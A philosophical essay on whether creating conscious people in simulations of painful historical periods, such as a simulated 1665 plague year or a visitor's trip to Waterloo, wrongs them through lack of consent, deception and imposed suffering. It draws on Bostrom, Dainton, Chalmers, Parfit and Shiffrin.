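# Simulating self-aware people in painful periods of history: consent, deception and whether the unaware can be wronged

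## What a simulated participant is, and what it means to wrong one

A historical simulation is an artificial world that reproduces a past period, with conscious people living in it. Nobody has built one, and philosophers disagree about whether anybody could. They took up the idea in the early 2000s, largely because of an argument that we may be living in such a world. Whether it would be acceptable to make one is a separate question, and a hard one when the period is painful. Its people would suffer and die in a plague, a famine or a war without ever learning that someone had arranged it. Little has been written about the ethics of this exact case, and most of the useful arguments come from related debates about having children, research on human subjects and the treatment of the dead.

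Suppose a simulation re-creates London in the summer of 1665 for historians studying how the plague spread from parish to parish. Margery, a woman who lives there, does not know that her world is simulated. She remembers a childhood in Kent, a marriage, and two children she buried in July. In August she finds a swelling in her groin. The parish shuts her in her house and paints a red cross on the door, and five days later she dies in great pain.

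Margery might have three complaints against her simulators, meaning whoever creates, runs or can stop her world. She never agreed to live in that world, and perhaps nobody could have asked her. She also holds false beliefs about where and when she is living, and the simulators need her to keep holding them. And she dies without finding out, so she could never have voiced a complaint, which may make one doubt that she has one. These problems of consent, deception and unawareness don't always occur together. Had the simulators explained everything to Margery on her first day, they would have deceived nobody but would still have put her there without asking. A tourist who signs up for a week in the plague year, and asks to forget having signed, has consented but spends the week mistaken about everything around her. If the simulators somehow woke Margery after her death and told her the truth,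 she would no longer be unaware, but they would still have misled her all her life and never have had her agreement.

### Two ways to make a plague year

Margery is a participant, which here means any conscious, self-aware person living in a simulation. A person is self-aware if she can think of herself as a person with a past and a future, even if she doesn't know that her world is simulated. A participant who doesn't know this is an unaware participant.

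In *Innocence Lost*, Dainton (2002) counts an experience as simulated if someone produces it by non-standard means and controls it to some degree. He adds that a simulated experience is still a real experience, so Margery's pain is real pain. He then separates "soft" simulations, in which a computer program generates the stream of consciousness, from "hard" ones, which tamper directly with the neural hardware that ordinarily produces it. Plainer names for the two are "computer-run" and "brain-fed".

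In a computer-run simulation, Margery has no brain outside the machine. A program does what a brain would do, and any mind she has comes from that. In a brain-fed simulation, she has a living brain outside the machine. Implants stimulate its sensory cortex so that she sees the street and smells the smoke. Other implants read her intention to walk from the motor cortex and move a virtual body to match, while her physical body lies still on a couch. False memories of Kent can temporarily override the brain's earlier memories. In an example from Dainton's *Natural evil*, a child of the early 22nd century spends a few hours of a history lesson as an ordinary person of the early 21st, with no memory of being a pupil until the lesson is over. Dainton also describes a version that needs no computer, in which a drug puts people into a lifelike dream and a little reading beforehand sets its theme.

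That child is a visitor, a participant who had a life outside the simulation, entered it and may have forgotten doing so. Margery, as described, is an inhabitant, a participant whom the simulators created inside the simulation and who has no earlier life elsewhere. Inhabitants would usually be computer-run and visitors brain-fed, but someone could grow a brain in a vat and feed it nothing except the 17th century, which would make a brain-fed inhabitant. The difference between inhabitants and visitors matters a great deal for consent, because only visitors existed beforehand and could have been consulted. It also matters for what the simulators have done to a person's mind. Dainton distinguishes participants who keep their original psychology from those who receive a replacement, and he notes that anyone who has only ever lived in a simulation has an original psychology by definition. Margery's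 memories of Kent may be inaccurate, but they did not replace an earlier psychology.

Margery's neighbours may not be participants at all. Dainton distinguishes communal simulations, in which the people around her have minds of their own, from individual ones, which have only one subject. If Margery is that one subject, her grief for her children is real even though the children never had minds. He also distinguishes active simulations, whose subjects make their own choices, from passive ones, in which the program fixes every decision in advance while the subject feels she is deciding freely. In a passive simulation, Margery could not agree to or refuse anything, whatever anyone told her. The moral questions are most pressing in simulations that are both active and communal, where there are many victims who make their own decisions.

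### Whether anyone is there

The best-known reason for thinking about computer-run worlds is the simulation argument, set out in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003). If civilizations like ours often survive long enough to gain enormous computing power, and some of them use it to simulate very many of their ancestors, then simulated people with experiences like ours will vastly outnumber the original ones. Someone with no evidence about which group she belongs to should then think it very likely that she is simulated. So at least one of three things is true: almost no civilization gets that far, almost none of those that do cares to run such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. Bostrom calls these worlds ancestor simulations, meaning historical simulations that include the mental lives of all or most people of a past period. An ancestor simulation of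 1665 would include the people of Peking as well as those of London.

All this assumes that a mind does not need any particular material, which Bostrom does not try to prove. He relies on only a modest version of this assumption, that a program would be conscious if it copied the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, such as synapse by synapse. He allows that a program that merely behaves like a person might not be conscious.

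Functionalists have a reason to agree with him, because they define a mental state by its causal role. On their view, pain is the state that injury causes, and that in turn causes wincing, complaint and the wish for it to stop. Anything with the right organization can have it, whether its parts are neurons or transistors. Dainton is unpersuaded, because he thinks functionalists leave out what an experience feels like, which is what makes it an experience. This objection is weaker against a variant of functionalism that David Chalmers has explored. Chalmers accepts that feelings are more than causal roles, but proposes that laws of nature link them to the right causal organization, so that a faithful computer copy of a brain would also have feelings.

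The biological view conflicts with both. John Searle, its best-known defender, holds that consciousness depends on the brain's biological processes. He expects a program that models those processes to produce no experience, just as a model of digestion produces no nourishment. Many dualists, who hold that the mind is not physical, also deny that a computer could have a mind. Dainton describes philosophers of mind as "hopelessly divided" over whether computers could sustain consciousness.

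If the biological view is right, the computer-run Margery has no experiences. The machine computes a body's movements and cries, but there is no one to suffer, give consent, be deceived or be wronged. This argument doesn't apply to the brain-fed Margery, because a brain produces her experience. A materialist might object that implants on that scale would disrupt a brain too much for consciousness to survive. Dainton concedes that nobody can rule this out, but he thinks it unlikely, since the implants would only trigger neurons, not replace them, and researchers can already trigger neurons on a small scale. The brain-fed Margery could also have experiences if dualism is true. Dualists accept that events in the brain shape what a person sees and feels, so a device that controlled the brain could make an immaterial mind experience the plague year.

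If the biological view is right, the likely victims are mostly visitors, because most brains belong to people who already have lives outside the simulation. Someone who agrees with Searle can stop worrying about billions of computer-made inhabitants but is still responsible for the schoolchild and for any brain grown for the simulation. A simulator who is unsure whether Searle is right cannot be sure that her simulated plague year contains no conscious people. The questions about consent, deception and unaware victims matter only if the participants are conscious.

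### Why a simulated person would count

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argues that consciousness is what gives a being this status. He imagines a runaway trolley that will kill one conscious human unless the driver diverts it onto a track where it will kill five philosophical zombies, beings that closely resemble humans but have no inner experience. Most people he has polled would divert it, which shows that they give consciousness at least some weight. Chalmers favours the stronger conclusion that a being with no capacity for consciousness has no moral status, though he admits that his intuition wavers when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies.

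Peter Singer uses a narrower test for moral status, the capacity to suffer or to enjoy something. Chalmers disagrees. He imagines a being that thinks and perceives but feels no pleasure or pain, and says it would be monstrous to kill one just to save an hour on the way to work. The dispute doesn't affect a simulated plague victim, who has moral status on either view.

Self-awareness is the other common candidate for what gives a being moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes how some philosophers reserve the highest status for beings with sophisticated capacities, such as awareness of oneself as a continuing subject of mental states, or the ability to set one's own ends by reasoning. The usual objection is that infants lack these capacities, and a faithful simulation of 1665 would include many dying infants. It is therefore doubtful that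 a being must be self-aware to matter at all. Self-awareness is still relevant here because only someone who can think about her own past and future can be wrong about where she came from or refuse what is going to happen to her.

None of these accounts depends on what a being is made of, which is why many philosophers think a conscious person would still have moral status if she were running on a computer. Chalmers argues that a perfect simulation of a human brain has the same sort of consciousness as the brain, and that if consciousness is all that matters for moral status, simulated humans have the same status as other humans. He suggests that anyone reluctant to value "a few computer processes" as highly as a human life imagine that we are the simulated ones, and ask whether our simulators could rightly kill five of us to save one of them.

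Some philosophers disagree, because they ground full moral status in membership of the human species. A simulated woman without cells or ancestors would have difficulty meeting that condition, so she would need to qualify in some other way. Others might say that a simulated life is worth less than an original one that feels the same. Dainton considers this as an objection to creating such lives, on the grounds that we shouldn't impose on others an existence we would avoid ourselves. He finds it weak, partly because participants in an active, communal world lead their own lives among other people who do the same. He treats an objection from deception as potentially more serious. Even if a simulated life were worth less, that would not justify mistreating the person living it.

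### Harm, wrong and agreement

Harming someone means making her life go worse than it otherwise would, or putting her in a bad state. Wronging her means breaching a duty owed to her, so that she has a complaint whether or not she is harmed. A new baker who ruins the old one across the street by making better bread harms his rival without wronging anyone. A friend who promises to return your car by noon but, out of laziness, brings it back at four wrongs you, even if you didn't need it that day and are no worse off.

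The two readings of "harm" need to be distinguished because they give different results for different participants. A visitor who spends a week dying of plague has a worse week than she would have had at home. Margery's week can't be compared in this way, because she would not have existed without the simulation. But she is still in a bad state when she has fever and buboes, whatever the alternative was.

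Whether "wronging" adds anything to "harming" depends partly on one's moral theory. A utilitarian can condemn the plague year for the suffering in it without saying that the simulators owed Margery anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival approach, on which there are strong reasons, for a person's own sake, not to interfere with her, even if the interference causes no harm. Anyone who acts against these reasons without justification wrongs her. This approach makes it much easier to argue that a simulator wronged someone by deceiving her painlessly or by simulating her without her consent.

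The usual way to avoid wronging people is to ask for their consent, and medical ethics has the most developed account of what consent involves. Nir Eyal notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* that a person consents to an act under a certain description. Margery consents to many things, including her marriage and having her swelling lanced, but she hasn't consented to living in a simulation, because no one has ever described her life to her that way.

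Informed consent requires that the person be competent, meaning able to understand and decide. Someone must disclose the relevant facts to her, and she must understand them. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, hold that competence and willingness are not enough if she doesn't understand what she is authorizing. Her agreement must be voluntary, which rules out coercion. She must also be able to withdraw it. By the standard Eyal describes, it is impermissible to continue once a patient changes her mind, even if she has agreed repeatedly. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress have a longer list, reproduced in another reference article titled *Informed Consent*, that also includes the decision itself and the act of authorizing the plan.

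A person can be competent to consent without knowing that she lives in a simulation. Margery runs a household and could follow an explanation if she got one. But consent also requires disclosure and understanding, and she has neither. Nobody threatens her, but nobody makes her an offer either, so she has no choice to make, voluntarily or otherwise. She also can't withdraw, because she can't ask to leave a simulation she doesn't know she is in.

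Ignorance does not always invalidate consent. Eyal notes that a volunteer can validly join a drug trial whose side effects are still unknown to science. But in that case the researchers don't know about the side effects either, whereas Margery's simulators know what she doesn't.

When a person cannot consent at the time, there are two possible substitutes. Advance consent is agreement given beforehand to something that will happen when one can no longer agree or refuse, and only a visitor can give it. Hypothetical consent is the agreement a person would have given if asked. Some critics of "presumed consent" in medicine call it a fiction. Eyal reads it more charitably, as reasonably ascribing agreement to someone when most people would agree and nothing suggests that this person wouldn't. Nobody could claim this about Margery's last five days taken by themselves, though the claim is less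 absurd when made about her whole life.

Eyal observes that a person's refusal of an intervention in their body often stands even when they lack the information that valid consent would require. If Margery begs God to stop the pain, she is objecting to the plague and has never heard of simulators. But the simulators are inflicting the plague on her, so she has arguably refused what they are doing.

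## Inhabitants who are created without being asked

Suppose the simulators expand from one summer in one city to a full ancestor simulation of the 17th century. The simulation follows the historical record, including the wars and famines. Margery is now one of hundreds of millions of inhabitants.

Bostrom briefly considered whether ethics might stop nearly all advanced civilizations from running ancestor simulations. On his estimate, computing power would not stop them, because a computer with the mass of a large planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. These civilizations might all come to accept a prohibition "because of the suffering that is inflicted on the inhabitants of the simulation", but Bostrom doubted that they would. He wrote that "it is not clear that creating a human race is immoral", since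 we tend to think it a very good thing that our own race exists. He added that a moral consensus would achieve little unless a civilization could enforce it.

Bostrom was arguing about probabilities and didn't need to settle the moral question, but his reason for doubt is weaker than it looks. One can be glad humanity exists without approving of an act that would repeat all its plagues. Many people are glad their country exists but would be horrified by a proposal to refight the wars that made it.

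Rick Searle (not the philosopher John Searle) makes a different objection in *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe*, a 2013 essay on the blog Utopia or Dystopia. He argues that Bostrom judges the matter from our present point of view, though we would not be the ones running the simulation. Searle expects that a civilization able to create conscious people would already have escaped pain and death, so it would be bringing back two things it considered horrors. That is a guess about the future, but simulators who had never lost a child would have less excuse for regarding such deaths as a normal part of life.

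Dainton gives the fullest defence of ancestor simulations. He agrees that some simulations would be abhorrent, such as one whose inhabitants suffer nothing but pointless torment. But he argues that human history contains immense happiness as well as misery, and that most people, on balance, are glad to have had the chance to live. The inhabitants of a faithful simulation would feel about their lives as we do about ours. Dainton therefore asks whether it might even be immoral not to create them if we could. He doesn't think this settles the question, and goes on to consider objections.

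The suggestion that refusing might be wrong is harder to defend. If the simulators decide against the project, Margery will never exist, so nobody is deprived of a life or has a complaint. Shea (2017), in *The Problem of Evil in Virtual Worlds*, assumes that we have no obligation to create new beings, even happy ones, but that creating them is sometimes permissible. He notes that philosophers dispute both assumptions. Stuart Rachels argues that it is good to bring worthwhile lives into the world, and David Benatar argues that procreation is always wrong. Even if Rachels is right and there is some reason to create people who will be glad to exist, it would be a reason to create the gladdest people possible, and the 17th century would be a poor choice for that aim.

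### Looking for a substitute for consent

Only someone who exists can consent, and Margery doesn't exist until the simulators start their program. By the time she is old enough to answer a question, they have already created her. Better procedures wouldn't help, because she never exists while the decision is still open.

We need to ask people before we do things to them only when asking is possible, so Margery can't complain that the simulators didn't ask her. A simulator could offer this as an excuse, but when we can't ask someone, we don't usually conclude that we may do whatever we like to them. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient to save his life, but not to practise a new technique. It also doesn't help much that Margery didn't exist when the simulators made their decision. A landlord who covers a nursery in lead paint can wrong a child who falls ill there ten years later,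 even if the child didn't exist when he painted it.

Since the simulators can't get Margery's agreement in advance, they might appeal to hypothetical consent and say that she would have agreed if anyone had been able to ask. A doctor who says this about an unconscious accident victim has facts to support it. The victim presumably wants to return to his life, and he may have a wife who knows what he thinks about blood transfusions. There are no such facts about Margery before she exists. We can imagine her looking over her whole life in advance and deciding whether to live it, but then we have to give this imagined chooser some preferences. Margery's own preferences, including her faith and her love for her children, come from the life she is supposed to be deciding about. If we leave them out, it is hard to see why the chooser is Margery.

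People who try the exercise get very different answers. Seneca, writing to console a mother whose son had died, claimed that nobody would accept life if they knew beforehand what it was. Dainton's view that most people are glad to exist suggests that most would accept. Neither is reporting anything Margery said or wanted.

Seana Shiffrin's *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999) gives four reasons for distrusting hypothetical consent to being created. Nobody is greatly harmed if we don't create the person. If we do, she may suffer severely. She can't escape her situation without great hardship. And our guess about what she would accept isn't based on anything about her. Shiffrin was writing about ordinary children, but all four reasons apply to Margery, and the second, the risk of severe suffering, is stronger in her case because anyone who has read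 about 1665 knows what is coming.

The simulators could also wait until their inhabitants exist and then ask them. On a spring morning in 1665, a voice might tell Margery that her world is a simulation, that plague will reach her street in August, and that she may say whether she wishes to continue. She might tell her husband or the parish priest, and she would leave London. If the simulators asked everyone in the parish, the streets would be empty by June, and historians who wanted to know how the plague spread from house to house would instead learn how people react to being told they are simulated. Nobody in the original 1665 was told this, so asking the inhabitants a serious question would turn the simulation into a different history from that morning on.

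The simulators have the technical means to avoid this problem. Bostrom imagines a director who edits the brain states of anyone who notices something odd, or rewinds the simulation a few seconds and runs it again. They could therefore ask Margery, record her answer and delete the conversation. If she said no, they would have to let her out, and the history would change anyway. If she said yes, she would not remember in August that she had a choice, so she could not change her mind when the fever started. They might instead copy her, question the copy and leave the original undisturbed. But the copy would be another conscious woman created without being asked, and they would learn from her only what Margery would have said.

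It also matters what happens to the people who refuse. If the only alternative to living through the plague year is being switched off, their consent is hardly voluntary. A fair offer would include somewhere else to live, but a simulator who can provide that would have to explain why she didn't put them there to begin with.

### The people whom gladness leaves out

Dainton's argument needs no conversation with anyone. It relies on what the inhabitants come to feel about their lives. In May, with two children playing in the yard, Margery is probably glad to be alive, and a simulator might take this as approval after the event. (Whether research subjects can excuse a deception by approving of it afterwards is a related problem, with evidence of its own.)

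Her gladness is good evidence that her life, up to that point, has been worth living. But being glad to exist is different from being glad about everything that someone has done to you. She thanks God for her life in May and begs him to end the pain in August, and she can mean both. An adult whose parents beat him may be very glad that they had him, but that isn't evidence that he didn't mind the beatings.

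The more serious difficulty is that many inhabitants die too young to form an opinion. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and Child Death in the Human Environment of Evolutionary Adaptation*, collected mortality figures for a range of past societies. On average, about a quarter of infants died in their first year, and nearly half of all children died before adulthood. To estimate the computing power a simulation would need, Bostrom assumes that about 100 billion people have ever lived. If death rates were similar for most of history, an ancestor simulation of all of it would contain tens of billions of children who died.

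Margery's two children are typical. A boy of four can enjoy his life, but he can't look at it as a whole and decide that it was worth having, and neither can a baby who dies at three weeks. The claim that most people are glad to have existed therefore covers only those who survived long enough to judge, and when we make it today, we are also generalizing from people who have antibiotics.

These lives were short, but they may still have been worth living. The boy was fed, carried about and played with for four years, and his mother would be indignant at the suggestion that he'd have been better off without those years. The suggestion is much more plausible for the baby, who was ill for most of her three weeks. But the simulators can't appeal to either child's endorsement of their own life, because neither child gave one.

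The survivors' gladness can't substitute for the children's consent, because consent matters only when it comes from the person who is harmed. A merchant who is content at sixty can't forgive the simulators on behalf of someone else's baby. The simulators might still argue that the survivors' gladness outweighs what happened to the children. A utilitarian can accept that argument, since he adds up good and bad experiences and doesn't need anyone's permission.

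Shea finds it plausible that one shouldn't create a world whose inhabitants have, on average, lives not worth living, but this rule faces the same difficulty. He offers it as a minimum and says that less extreme cases are harder. The average can be positive in a world where half the children die, as long as the other half do well enough. Someone who thinks that each inhabitant has her own claim will want to know about the worst lives too.

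### Would a gentler history have been better for Margery?

There is a well-known reason to doubt that Margery would have existed in a history without the plague that killed her. This complicates the obvious complaint on her behalf, which is that the simulators could have chosen a gentler history.

Derek Parfit set out the general problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a girl of fourteen who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start in life. If she waited several years, she could give a child a much better start, but it would be a different child, from a different egg and sperm. The child she has can't say that he would have been better off if she had waited. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Shea connects it to creating virtual people who suffer.

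Applied to the simulators, the argument goes like this:

1. Who comes into existence depends on exactly which egg and sperm meet. If Margery's parents had conceived a month later, they would have had another child.
2. Large events change who meets whom and when they conceive. Parfit asks how many of us could claim that we would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.
3. A history without plagues, famines or wars would therefore soon contain different people. Plague had been killing Londoners for three centuries before 1665, so in a world that had never had it, Margery's grandparents would probably not have existed, and nor would she.
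4. Margery's life, taken as a whole, was worth living, despite how it ended.
5. So the simulators did not make her worse off by choosing the harsher history. Her alternative was never to exist.
6. If an act wrongs someone only when it makes her worse off, they did not wrong her.

The same reasoning applies to almost every other inhabitant. This leads to the strange result that the simulators can choose the worst century on record instead of a pleasant one and wrong hardly anyone.

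The argument is weaker for simulators than for parents. Step 4 is false for anyone whose life was bad on the whole, such as the baby who lived for three weeks and was ill for most of them. We can see that something has gone wrong for her without comparing her world with a gentler one.

Step 3 is plausible if the simulators remove the plague from the beginning, but it fails if they wait until August 1665, when Margery is a grown woman, and remove the infection from her blood. She would then survive as the same person, with the same childhood in Kent. The simulators could do this on any day of her illness. Parfit's problem may excuse their choice of starting conditions, but it can't excuse them for letting her die.

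It may not even excuse the starting conditions. Step 1 is about human reproduction, and the inhabitants of a computer-run simulation don't come from real eggs and sperm. If the simulators can store the state in which Margery's life begins, they could start a baby with the same simulated brain in a world without plague. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person, and so about whether that baby would be Margery, but the simulators can't simply rely on an argument about human reproduction.

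They do have a reply about August. They made this world to study the plague, and would have had no reason to make it if they had been willing to cure people. Margery therefore exists only because they were determined not to help her. A case in Gregory Kavka's 1982 article *The Paradox of Future Individuals* shows what is wrong with this reply. A couple who weren't planning to have children accept money from a rich man to produce a child who will be his slave. The child would not have existed without the bargain, and we can suppose that a slave's life is still better than none. Hardly anyone thinks this makes the bargain acceptable. Once the child exists, he has the same claim to freedom as any other child, and the couple can't cancel it by pointing to their reason for having him.

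Step 6 is doubtful as well. In *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986), James Woodward describes an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The airline has unintentionally saved the man's life, but it has still wronged him, because it owed him equal treatment. If that is right, Margery can have a complaint without showing that some other history would have been better for her.

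Parfit looked for a principle he could use to condemn such choices without appealing to any particular victim. He proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the others would have had. This seems true, and it counts against simulating 1665 rather than a gentler world with the same number of people. But it is a criticism of the simulators' choice as a whole, and a stranger reading about the case could make it as well as Margery could.

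### A benefit that breaks someone's arm

Shiffrin's argument does give her one. Shiffrin counts a bad condition such as pain or injury as a harm in itself, without comparing it to another life. The same act can therefore both harm and benefit you, and the harm remains even if you are better off overall.

Shiffrin gives the example of a man called Wealthy, who wants to give some of his money to the already comfortable people on a neighbouring island. He can't visit them or send a message, so he flies over and drops cubes of gold, each worth five million dollars. He takes care not to hit anyone, but he knows there is some risk. Most of the islanders are delighted, but a cube hits one of them, called Unlucky, and breaks his arm. Unlucky admits that the money leaves him better off overall, even with the broken arm, but he isn't sure he would have agreed to the risk if Wealthy had been able to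 ask.

Shiffrin thinks that Wealthy has wronged him and owes him an apology and compensation for the arm, even though the gold is worth far more than the medical bills. She contrasts this with a rescue. If you have to break an unconscious man's arm to pull him out of a burning car, you may do it without asking, because you are saving him from something worse. Wealthy injured a man only to give him something extra, and for that he needed the man's permission.

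Creating Margery isn't a rescue either, because there is nothing bad about not existing that the simulators could have saved her from. On Shiffrin's view, they have given her a large benefit she didn't ask for, along with terrible injuries, and the benefit doesn't excuse the injuries. Their position is worse than Wealthy's, because he meant to help the islanders and tried not to hit them. The simulators want to learn about the plague, and Margery's illness is part of what they are producing.

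An important difference between the cases is that Unlucky had a life and a sound arm before the gold arrived, and Wealthy interfered with both, whereas Margery had no earlier life to interfere with. The illness was already in her future when her life began. A critic could say that Unlucky's complaint depends on this earlier life, but it does so less if the harm is the pain itself.

The more common objection is that Shiffrin's argument proves too much. Every child will at some time be ill, frightened and bereaved, and will eventually die, and no child has agreed to any of it. If it is wrong to impose such things on someone for a benefit she didn't request, ordinary parents do wrong too. Benatar accepts that conclusion, but most people take it as a sign that the argument is mistaken. Shiffrin takes a position between these. She claims that having children is a morally risky thing to do to somebody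 and that parents may owe their children something for it, but not that it is always impermissible.

### Parents and simulators

The simulators could point out that parents in 1665 had children knowing how many of them would die, and that we don't call those parents criminals. Margery made the same choice. If she was entitled to bring a child into a world with plague in it, the simulators could argue that they were too.

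The best answer is that Margery had no other world to offer. She could have a child who might catch the plague or no child at all. She couldn't get rid of the disease, and when her children fell ill she did everything she knew how to. The simulators wrote the disease into the program, or copied it in from the records, and could delete it during the boy's fever. Margery and the simulators exposed the child to the same risk, but only the simulators could remove it.

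Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, bases his account of creators' duties on a comparison with parenthood. He argues that creating morally significant artificial beings may be even more problematic than becoming a parent, because developers have more control. They decide what the beings are like and what environment they live in, whereas parents at best play an active part in producing the child. In his view, creators' responsibility for what follows depends on how far they can predict, correct or stop events.

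Some parents have more control than this. A couple may know that they carry a serious genetic disease, and some can choose among embryos. Our judgements seem to change as parents' control increases. We sympathize with parents whose child inherits a painful illness that nobody could have foreseen, but we would think very differently of parents who selected an embryo because it had the illness and they wanted to study it. The historians resemble the second set of parents.

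A simulator of 1665 can leave out the plague unless she insists on historical accuracy. Shea points out that the creators of a virtual world could prevent a good deal of suffering by leaving out certain pathogens. He was thinking mainly of animals, but the point applies equally to people. Creators can also judge how people will fare on average without knowing how each life will go. Shea's example is that anyone can tell that the average person will be worse off in a zombie apocalypse than in a prosperous world devoted to art and science. The simulators of a plague year have even better information, because they have the burial records.

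The creators could also try the traditional defence of God, that a good creator allows suffering for the sake of free will. Shea doesn't think this excuses human creators. If they make a violent world, its villains may be responsible for their crimes, but the creators could have made a more peaceful one. Free will also has nothing to do with bacterial disease, or with harm to children too young to make such choices. The Utopia or Dystopia essay cites an older reply by the 17th-century philosopher Pierre Bayle, who compared such a creator to a negligent parent. Children need some freedom to grow up well, but no decent parent allows a freedom that she knows will lead to her child's death.

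Parents also usually share their children's world. They may catch the same plague, and they grieve if the child dies. The simulators risk nothing, which removes one of the usual reasons for trusting someone who imposes a danger on others, though it doesn't prove that they are acting wrongly.

### What the creators owe

If having children is sometimes permissible and creating Margery is much harder to defend, we still need to ask what a decent simulator would have to do. Gualeni supposes that we ourselves are simulated, and that our creators are morally advanced and see it as a basic duty to respect the autonomy and integrity of any being with interests of its own. He then asks how such creators could have made a world like ours.

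If the creators couldn't fully predict or control the simulation, Gualeni finds two possible justifications for making it. Ours may be the first simulation in which beings of moral importance appeared, so the creators had no warning. They would then be justified in having made this one, but not in making another after seeing what happened. Or they may have known the risks and expected what they learned to bring benefits large enough to outweigh the suffering. Gualeni compares the second justification to the utilitarian case for experiments on animals.

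The makers of a historical simulation can't plead ignorance, because they choose the period for what they know happened in it. They can still appeal to the benefits, but consent was supposed to restrict that kind of justification. Even someone who accepts it in principle should ask whether the historians need conscious people. The Utopia or Dystopia essay proposes testing ancestor simulations against the American rules for research on live animals, which require that the work can produce new information, that no alternative would do, that the knowledge is important and that the animals are treated humanely. The essay argues that a simulation might pass the first test but probably wouldn't pass the others. Someone who wants to experience the Battle of Gettysburg, it argues, doesn't need the soldiers around him to feel the surgeon's saw.

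Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, suggests that some harmful experiments could use simulated subjects who are unconscious or who have only pleasant experiences. Unconscious figures who walk, trade and fall ill in the right proportions might be enough for a study of how plague moves between parishes. They would be less useful for finding out what it was like to be shut in a house with a red cross on the door. Saad also draws attention to the number of subjects who could be involved. Researchers who wanted to know how often an outcome occurs would presumably run their simulation many times, and each run with conscious subjects would include another Margery who dies in August.

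Gualeni doubts that creators with complete control over a world could be benevolent and still leave suffering in it. He argues that even if they needed to observe the suffering, they could later edit it out or rewind the world, so that in the inhabitants' experience it never happened. He concludes that a painful world under full control would most likely be one its creators had forgotten to supervise.

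It is doubtful that the simulators could undo the pain afterwards. If they let Margery die, then rewind to July and run a version in which she recovers, the recovered Margery remembers no agony, but a conscious woman was still in agony for five days. Gualeni makes a similar point about a different case, a simulation whose whole history exists at once. He says that editing it would only create another simulation and would not change what anyone had experienced in the first. It is hard to see why rewinding would do any better. The simulators could spare Margery the pain by curing her on the first day of her fever in the original run.

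Chalmers says less about particular duties, but in *Reality+* he notes that cosmologists can simulate galaxies without asking an ethics board, and that the moral problems begin when someone simulates minds. His extreme case is an intelligence agency that wants to know how people react to torture, so it creates humans with fully simulated brains and tortures them. If they are conscious, he says, this is morally horrific. The historians too are inflicting great pain on conscious people in order to observe the results. They could protest that they are only reproducing what nature once did, but it is no comfort to the simulated people that others suffered something similar in the original 1665.

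In the 2022 Future of Life Institute interview *David Chalmers on Reality Virtual Worlds and the Problems of Philosophy*, Chalmers adds that we shouldn't kill simulated people because it is convenient, or indiscriminately create them and turn them off. "Indiscriminately" leaves room for creating them with good reason and proper care. But a simulator who has second thoughts in the middle of the plague year can't put things right by switching the machine off, because that would kill everyone in it. Gualeni likewise considers that an advanced civilization might regard such a shutdown as a kind of genocide. She can instead keep the world running and remove the plague. Margery would then survive the year, though historians would lose their simulation of 1665 as it happened.

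## Visitors who agree in advance to forget

Margery's simulators couldn't ask for her consent before she existed. Visitors already have lives outside the simulation, so they can sign a consent form before they go in. But once inside, they may forget both their outside lives and their agreement.

Dainton describes such a visitor in *Innocence Lost*. A 22nd-century worker, run down by his job, decides to spend a couple of days in the virtual past. He induces a controlled hallucination in himself and wakes up in early 19th-century England, during the Napoleonic wars. Because he chose the fully immersive version, he believes he is a typical person of the period. Dainton admits that in a sense the man is deliberately deceived, but can't see anything wrong with it, because he freely chose to impose a short and harmless delusion on himself. The makers of an ancestor simulation, by contrast, impose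 a delusion on billions of people who never invited it.

Dainton's other example of a visitor, in *Natural evil*, is a schoolchild who spends a few hours in a simulation of the early 21st century as a history lesson. She remembers the trip vividly afterwards, and in her time schools have been giving such lessons for decades. Dainton sees "no obvious harm" in short, solitary simulations that people enter voluntarily for entertainment or education, but he doesn't discuss whether a child enters a school lesson voluntarily.

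Most people would probably agree with him about the tired worker. But that trip is brief, pleasant and solitary, and an adult chose it for himself. A visit to a painful period of history might be none of these. To see what happens as the trip changes, we can call the worker Daniel and use the name Will for the man he believes he is during the trip.

### A wound, forty years and a schoolchild

Suppose the trip takes Will to Waterloo. A musket ball breaks his thigh, and a surgeon takes off the leg without anaesthetic. Will dies the next morning, worrying that his wife will have nobody to support her. Daniel then wakes up on his couch, uninjured.

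This delusion is no longer harmless, though it may still wrong nobody. We let people consent to pain when they box, climb mountains or give birth without drugs. But a mountaineer with frostbite knows that he chose to climb and roughly when he will get down, and Will has no such knowledge. He thinks he is dying and leaving a widow, which is a large part of his suffering. Before Daniel can agree to the surgery, he therefore has to understand both the surgery itself and what it would be like to undergo it without knowing that it will end on Sunday.

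Daniel wanted a rest, so the wound doesn't serve his purpose either. The company sold him a relaxing break in the age of Napoleon, and his agreement to that doesn't justify putting him through an amputation.

If Daniel remembers Waterloo as vividly as the child remembers her lesson, he may have nightmares about it for years. The operators could spare him these by deleting the memory. But Will's pain would have been just as bad, and nobody could then say from experience whether the trip had been worth it.

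Suppose two days outside feel like forty years inside. The operators could have Will wake up with false memories of forty years. Dainton's trips already need some false memories, since a typical person of the period remembers a childhood. Nobody would have lived through those forty years, so the toothaches Will remembers from them would never have hurt anyone. Alternatively, Will could live through all forty years, with his experience running about 7,300 times faster than normal. A living brain could hardly keep up, so the operators would presumably have to run a copy of Daniel's mind on a computer. It would then be doubtful that Daniel himself had made the trip.

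If someone does live through the forty years, it is no comfort that only a weekend has passed outside. Dainton mentions Iain Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, in which the inhabitants of computer-run hells suffer for vast stretches of subjective time. If Daniel is thirty when he signs, Will's life would be longer than Daniel's had been. Will would marry, learn a trade and come to care about things Daniel has never thought of. We allow people to commit to an unpleasant weekend, but we are much more suspicious when someone signs away decades with no way out. This is one reason courts won't enforce a contract to become a slave.

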